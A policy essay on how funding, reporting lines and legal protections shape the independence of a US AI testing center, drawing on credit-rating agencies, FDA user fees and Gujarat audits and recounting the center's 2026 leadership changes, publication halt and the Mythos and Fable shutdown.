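The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased rating agencies' exposure to lawsuits and penalties, but issuers could still choose and pay them. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015), a study of corporate bonds, found no evidence that the law made ratings more accurate or informative. Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015), an article about the study, explains that fear of the new penalties made agencies excessively conservative. The effect was strongest in industries where Moody's and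 Standard & Poor's had the most reason to protect their reputations, according to the CFA Institute's *Impact of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015).

The FRONTIER Act could have a similar effect. A verifier could lose its license for missing a danger, so a cautious firm could protect itself by reporting every conceivable problem. Officials who received ten alarming reports a year would then find it hard to tell which model needed attention. Still, some excess caution may be worth accepting when the possible harm is a catastrophe. The study also covered ordinary corporate bonds, not the mortgage securities at the center of the crisis, so it doesn't show that stronger penalties are always useless.

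Changing who pays may not be enough either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that an investor-paid agency, Egan-Jones, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Its customers had their own reason to want generous ratings, because a better rating let them hold these profitable bonds while setting aside less capital. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) accepts that issuers shop around for high ratings but argues that banning issuers from paying for ratings would not by itself make them more accurate.

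The same could happen in AI. An AI company's investors and large customers may want a model approved almost as much as the company does. If they hired the verifier, the developer would no longer control it directly, but the verifier would still work for a client that may not want it to find problems.

### Drug companies pay, but government scientists decide

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this conflict differently. Drug companies usually run and pay for the trials of their own products, but FDA scientists review the evidence and the agency decides whether to approve the drug. In the early 1990s the agency had too few reviewers, and the median review took 29 months, according to *PDUFA At-a-Glance* (2026), a summary from BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade group. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992 to let the agency charge companies fees and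 hire more staff.

Companies pay a fee when they submit an application and further fees for approved products. The application fee is the same whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug. BIO says that most reviews now take less than a year. The FDA now depends on the fees, which cover about 70 percent of its spending on drug review, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). Across the whole agency, fees supplied $3.3 billion of a $6.9 billion budget in 2025, according to BioSpace's *Threat to FDA User Fees Program Could Set US Back 35 Years*.

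The fee design limits an individual company's influence, since a company can't pick its reviewer or get its money back after a rejection. But the industry as a whole has more power. The program expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, according to Third Way's *Ten Things You Need to Know About the FDA User Fee Reauthorizations*. Those goals were designed to make reviews faster.

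The funding terms' emphasis on speed made the FDA stronger at approving drugs than at monitoring them afterward, without any company needing to influence a particular decision. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the growth in staff had mainly gone toward shorter reviews and related work. The first two versions of the law did not let the FDA use fees to monitor the safety of drugs after approval, and the third allowed only a little of this. The balance has since improved, and the American Action Forum's *Primer* describes an expansion of safety work after approval.

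It is harder to tell whether faster review made drugs less safe. The FDA and the industry both say standards did not fall, but neither is neutral. *PDUFA User Fees*, a 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office, compared how often companies withdrew drugs for safety reasons before and after the fees began. The rate was higher afterward, but how much higher depended on the years compared. Withdrawals are rare, so a few cases can change the rate a lot. The rate also doesn't measure the harm patients suffered earlier from waiting for useful drugs to be approved. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times*, an economics working paper, found little earlier evidence that could settle whether the FDA was too fast or too slow.

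Fees have not made the FDA secure. The law has a condition meant to stop Congress from using fees to replace its own funding, but in 2025 the administration eliminated 3,500 FDA positions, nearly 20 percent of the workforce. The current fee program runs only through FY2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports*. An agency that depends on regular renewals has to keep both Congress and the industry reasonably satisfied.

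A similar system for AI would let developers run many of the expensive tests on their own computers, under government rules. Public scientists would examine the full records and repeat the most important parts of the tests. The center would need fewer computers than if it ran every test itself, but it would still need expert staff.

But the FDA has advantages that the center lacks. Companies can't sell a new drug without its approval, and researchers have spent decades working out what a convincing drug trial looks like. The FDA also collects fees from many companies. If the center got most of its money from only about five developers, each would have more influence over the center's goals than a typical drug company has over the FDA's.

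### Which conditions for good inspection hold for AI?

Congress could fairly easily keep an AI verifier's income from depending on its verdict by copying Gujarat's random assignment and fixed fees instead of letting developers choose and pay their verifiers. Gujarat's system would need some changes for AI, because a verifier might take months to understand a developer's models and safeguards. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for work like this. A verifier might stay with one developer for two or three years and then have to move to another.

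Because there are few companies to test, only about ten assessments would be required a year, and the government could recheck part of each one. A 20 percent sample would cover only two assessments, far too few to calculate which verifiers were most accurate and pay them accordingly. Gujarat could base pay on accuracy because its auditors took thousands of readings. A small market might also make verifiers more careful to protect their reputations, but three large agencies dominated credit ratings before 2008 and their ratings were still unreliable.

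The lack of mature tests is a more serious obstacle. Rechecking can reveal that a verifier invented a result or ran a test carelessly, but it can't show that the test measures the right danger. Investors eventually learn whether a bond has defaulted, but a verifier who says that a model can't help someone build a biological weapon may never be proved right or wrong. The best verifiers would need a long time to earn a reputation for accuracy, and a lenient one could go unnoticed for years.

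The FAA originally delegated familiar work and kept new work in government, which seems right for AI too. Private firms could run established tests of hacking ability, for example, while public scientists concentrated on newer risks, such as models that speed up AI research. Much of the most important testing would stay with the government for now, because so little of it is routine. The center would need many more expert staff to do this. Otherwise, it could end up like the FAA's Boeing office, which was formally responsible for judgments it had too few people to make.

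Finally, somebody has to act on a bad result. The plants in Gujarat that cut their pollution were mostly those facing severe penalties. Better AI tests alone might not change what developers do. Even the FRONTIER Act would put much less pressure on a developer to fix a problem that fell short of an imminent catastrophe. Publicity might help, since a bad report about a famous AI company would get more attention than one about a textile mill.

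## How do money and reporting lines affect the center's independence?

The center relies on AI developers for access to unreleased models and for many of its experts, and on the administration for its leadership and for permission to publish. A larger budget would make the ties to industry easier to manage but would probably do much less to reduce political control. In 2026 the administration removed one director after four days, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, and drew its officials closer to the White House, while its allocation from Congress stayed the same.

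### Access to unreleased models

The center's access improved in 2026. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. Tom's Hardware reports that every major American developer now takes part in voluntary testing before release. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

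Developers often give the center versions of their models with weakened safeguards, or none. Suppose the center tests a model on 100 hacking tasks and the public version refuses 90 of them. The public version can't score above 10, but a user who found a way around the refusals might get it to complete 60. The center can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model itself, but it needs the developer's help to remove them from a closed one.

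Once a company releases a model, the center can buy access like any other customer, so a larger budget would pay for plenty of testing at that stage. It would not buy early access, an unrestricted version, or access to models that a company uses only internally. President Trump's executive order of 2 June kept early access voluntary. It called for a framework in which companies could offer models to the government up to 30 days before wider release, and an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. More staff would help because 30 days is not long to run the tests, read the records and leave the developer time to fix anything.

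A voluntary system also gives the center a reason to avoid offending developers. Only about five companies are at the frontier, so if one objected to a published assessment and stopped supplying models, the center would lose access to a large part of the field. But developers also have reason to stay because they get free testing, sometimes in classified settings and with experts from other agencies, and withdrawing would look suspicious.

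The government also has more forceful tools. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline. The secretary, not the center, holds that power, but a company deciding whether to cooperate would presumably keep it in mind.

### People who move between the center and the companies

The center recruits from the companies it tests because most of the experts work there. Collin Burns, its director for four days, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 Transformer described Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, as the center's head of AI safety. By September he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Private evaluators such as METR have similar ties.

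These moves aren't evidence that anyone went easy on a past or future employer. Former insiders may be stricter, since they know where to look. Federal ethics law bars employees from working on matters that affect their finances or a company with which they are negotiating a job. It can do little about friendships or the hope of a job offer that nobody has discussed.

More money would help by letting the center hire enough experts that some could recuse themselves. Suppose the center has four hacking experts and two of them came from Anthropic. If both stay out of tests of Anthropic's models, only two are left to do the work. A team of 20 with the same proportion of former Anthropic employees would still have ten available.

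An underfunded center is also more likely to borrow its experts. The Institute for Progress suggests borrowing staff from other agencies, which would continue to pay them, and from universities and nonprofits through temporary assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. It regards these arrangements as stopgaps that could not support even its limited version of the center. Borrowed staff have another employer to go back to, so a center that relied on them would have more conflicts of interest to manage.

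### Donations and other outside money

The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act would let private donors support the center. It would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies, charities and other partners could pay for activities at NIST. Members introduced the bill in the last Congress and again in this one. The Institute for Progress, which wants Congress to pass it, expects the foundation to fund large fellowship programs, industry partnerships and similar work that is hard to run under ordinary government rules. Congress would still have to fund the center's core work.

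That division is a useful safeguard, but it's weaker than it looks because a fellowship program helps determine who does the core work. If an AI company paid for ten fellows to work alongside a center's 22 employees, almost a third of the people there would be funded by a company whose models they might have to test.

The National Institutes of Health has long had a foundation of this kind, but passing money through it did not keep donors and officials apart in a trial of moderate drinking. Alcohol companies had pledged most of the trial's $100 million through the foundation. The agency ended the trial in 2018, and an internal review found that agency staff had courted the industry and framed the study in a way that favored finding a benefit from alcohol.

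A NIST Foundation would therefore need strict rules about donors. It could publish every gift and bar donors from attaching conditions about particular tests. The most effective rule would be to refuse money for the center from any developer whose models the center evaluates, although this would exclude the richest likely donors. Charities could still give, but some of their gifts would also be disputed. In 2023 critics objected to RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving and is also Transformer's main funder, and they would probably object to its funding the center.

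A donor can stop giving if it dislikes a decision, but drug companies can't stop paying the FDA's review fees for that reason. Suppose Congress gives the center $10 million and one developer adds $2 million a year through the foundation. If the developer stopped giving, the center would lose a sixth of its money, enough for about four employees. If Congress gave the center $84 million, the same gift would be about 2 percent of its money. A larger appropriation would make donations less necessary and safer to accept.

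Some developers have asked Congress for that larger appropriation. OpenAI called for a stronger center in early June 2026, according to Gizmodo, and by August the company had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News. Anthropic had signed the 2025 letter seeking $47.7 million for AI work at NIST. The companies would benefit from good free testing, and perhaps from the credibility it gives their products. But an appropriation gives them no leverage over the center once Congress has approved it, so their support is much less worrying than a donation would be. The powers they would accept along with the money matter more. Under OpenAI's proposed framework, the center could not block a release, whereas Anthropic proposed letting the government do so.

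The administration could also move existing public money to the center. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 70 percent of NIST's laboratory account is flexible. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, and other agencies could pay the center for evaluations. The loan from the Technology Modernization Fund is an earlier example. Public money keeps industry out of the center's funding, but officials can withhold this money as easily as they grant it, so the center would depend more on people it may need to contradict.

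### How political control tightened in 2026

The Commerce Department chose Burns to run the center in April 2026, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said only that the department wanted to go in a different direction. The Washington Post reported, and MeriTalk repeated, that the department replaced Burns because the White House had realized he used to work for Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk.

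Many people would worry if a recent Anthropic employee were in charge of testing Anthropic's models. But the usual remedy is recusal, and the department did not publicly cite a conflict of interest. The administration's quarrel with the company seems at least as likely an explanation.

A smaller episode followed. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that on 11 May the Commerce Department's announcement of the new testing agreements was missing from its website, six days after it was published. The link later led to the center's general website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the change. The center went on testing models, so the deletion may mean little by itself.

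The pause in publication was more serious. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the 2 June executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokesperson said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

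Some officials thought the order's classified hacking tests duplicated the center's existing work. CISA, one of the three agencies the order put in charge of the tests, had lost a third of its staff and faced a proposed cut of another $700 million, according to the Brennan Center.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards, or which model gives the best advice about a pathogen, could help an attacker. That justifies leaving out details or delaying publication until the developer has fixed the problem. But it is a poor reason to stop publishing altogether, because the public also needs to know which products are unsafe. In his letter of 26 June, Ted Budd cited the center's research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helps businesses avoid them (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

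The halt was only partial. The center finished an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it. CAISI (2026) found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Later that month the center and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. ABC News therefore overstated the halt in November when it described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

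But both of these assessments were about Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that even for those models, the center had reportedly stopped publishing what it learned about propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the center was to publish such findings "as appropriate", a phrase that leaves officials a lot of freedom. The public could still learn from the center how good a Chinese model was at hacking, but much less about the American models that most Americans use.

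### The shutdown of Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, three days after news of the halt, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had addressed the government's safety concerns, NDTV reported.

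The affair began when Amazon, a partner and investor in Anthropic, warned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent heard about the problem first and that Lutnick acted on President Trump's instructions. Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). So Amazon took its concern about the safety of a product made by a partner, and possibly a rival, straight to a cabinet member, and the decision followed.

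The center's own tests had little influence on that decision, but its staff seem to have had more influence over how the shutdown ended. Fall held technical meetings in Washington, and an unnamed U.S. official told Axios that the center and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. The official had an interest in making the process look rigorous, but the account is plausible.

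The center's advice would have been more useful before the order. Cybersecurity experts later told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness. The center tests models from all the major developers, so it was well placed to check whether Anthropic's were worse. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations the order was based on, who had prepared them, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access.

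Fall resigned in July after about three months in the job. A Commerce Department spokesperson told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had also become the center's acting director. Khanna described Fall as another leader the White House had ousted, but other coverage reported a resignation.

### Congress asks questions

On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials to ask how the administration decided that a model was dangerous enough to restrict, and what part the center and other agencies played (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They also asked whether outside experts could take part in testing and how a company could appeal. The senators argued that a reliable process needed a basis in law, and they requested an answer within 30 days.

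Khanna's 13 August letter to Lutnick was more directly about the center. He asked the secretary to justify the leadership changes, the deleted web page and the block on assessment reports, and to say whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He set a deadline of 1 September.

The signers of both letters belonged to the minority party, which can ask questions but usually can't issue subpoenas. Budd and Obernolte, both Republicans, had raised related concerns in June, but letters from individual members don't oblige an administration to change anything. The White House still did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center in November, according to the ABC News report.

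### Moving closer to the White House

Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the three senior officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. ABC News reported a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, told ABC that the center's officials had recently been told to answer informally to a White House office.

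This influence may have begun much earlier. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months before, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy. By November at least five senior officials, including Raman and Lutnick, had some claim to direct or coordinate a center with perhaps 22 employees.

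A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the center's leaders closer to AI decisions. The events of June partly support this. The center was far from the people who shut down Mythos and Fable, and its expertise reached them late. If its scientists had been in the room, they could have told Lutnick whether Amazon's finding was unusual. Supporters also think the change could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

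Britain's experience suggests that closeness to political leaders can be useful. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of its AI Security Institute, also advises the prime minister on AI. In Transformer's view, the institute has more influence across government than the American center does. But the institute also publishes much of its work, which makes it harder for a minister to misrepresent its scientists' findings.

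Critics of the American arrangement worry that political officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Cairncross's role gives this worry a concrete basis, since he would supervise people whose reports he had helped to stop. An informal arrangement is also hard for Congress to oversee, because a White House official could ask for a softer conclusion over the phone and nobody outside might find out.

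The promised funding is also uncertain. NIST still controls the center's budget, so the new supervisors can't provide more money themselves, although they could lobby for it.

### Would a larger budget have prevented this?

Underfunding does not appear to be the main cause of the center's dependence, because its freedom did not change in line with its budget. Congress allowed the center up to $10 million in both fiscal year 2025, when it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models, and fiscal year 2026, when officials restricted its publications. Meanwhile, the administration was asking Congress for $27 million for the following year. It evidently wanted a larger center, but also control over what the center made public.

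None of the reported reasons for the halt involved money. A center with $84 million and 185 employees would have received the same instruction on publishing and had to follow it. A higher salary for the director would not have kept Burns in the job either.

A more convincing, weaker claim is that funding can strengthen a testing office's position in disputes with officials, although it can't determine who has the final word. A small office is easier to overlook and has fewer allies. If many agencies and companies depended on the center's tests, more of them would complain when officials interfered. With more staff, the center could also have had a comparison of the major models' safeguards ready before Amazon called Bessent, although the administration might have ignored it.

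The causation may also run the other way. Political support helped the British institute get its money, and an American center that senior officials valued would probably grow more easily.

### Legal protections and the pending bills

Congress could protect the center's independence by law in several ways. The pending bills contain parts of these protections, but none appears to combine them for the center.

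| Protection | Likely effect on the events of 2026 | Closest provision in a pending bill |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the director | Could have made removing Burns more costly | H.R. 9363 would include the director in policy discussions, but doesn't appear to set a fixed term |
| Duty to publish | Would have made a general halt unlawful | The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish redacted assessments by private verifiers |
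| Right of access | Little, since the main developers were cooperating | The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make testing mandatory, but in the Energy Department |

A fixed term is probably the weakest of these. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump fired James Comey less than four years into his. Congress could also require the administration to explain a removal in advance, as it does for inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general without the required notice, and a judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them. Such rules make a removal politically riskier but don't prevent it, and they don't stop a frustrated director from resigning.

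A duty to publish would address the June halt. The law could require a public summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, with dangerous details in a classified annex for Congress. Officials who wanted to delay a summary would have to give the relevant committees a written reason. H.R. 9363 would help less, because its direct line to the National Security Council bypasses the Commerce Department but not the White House, and its consent rule would let a developer as well as an official keep parts of a report secret.

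Publication and access depend on each other. If Congress required the center to publish every result but left testing voluntary, a developer expecting a bad result could refuse to take part. A right of access would prevent that, especially if it covered unrestricted versions and internal models. But without a duty to publish, the administration could learn a great deal about dangerous models and tell the public very little. The FRONTIER Act reserves its strongest access rights for private verifiers.

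As a more modest step, Congress could use the statement accompanying the annual spending bill, without waiting for any of these bills, to set a minimum for the center's funding instead of a maximum. It could also direct NIST to send every completed assessment to the appropriations committees. The committees would have to renew these instructions each year, but Congress could at least notice if the assessments stopped.
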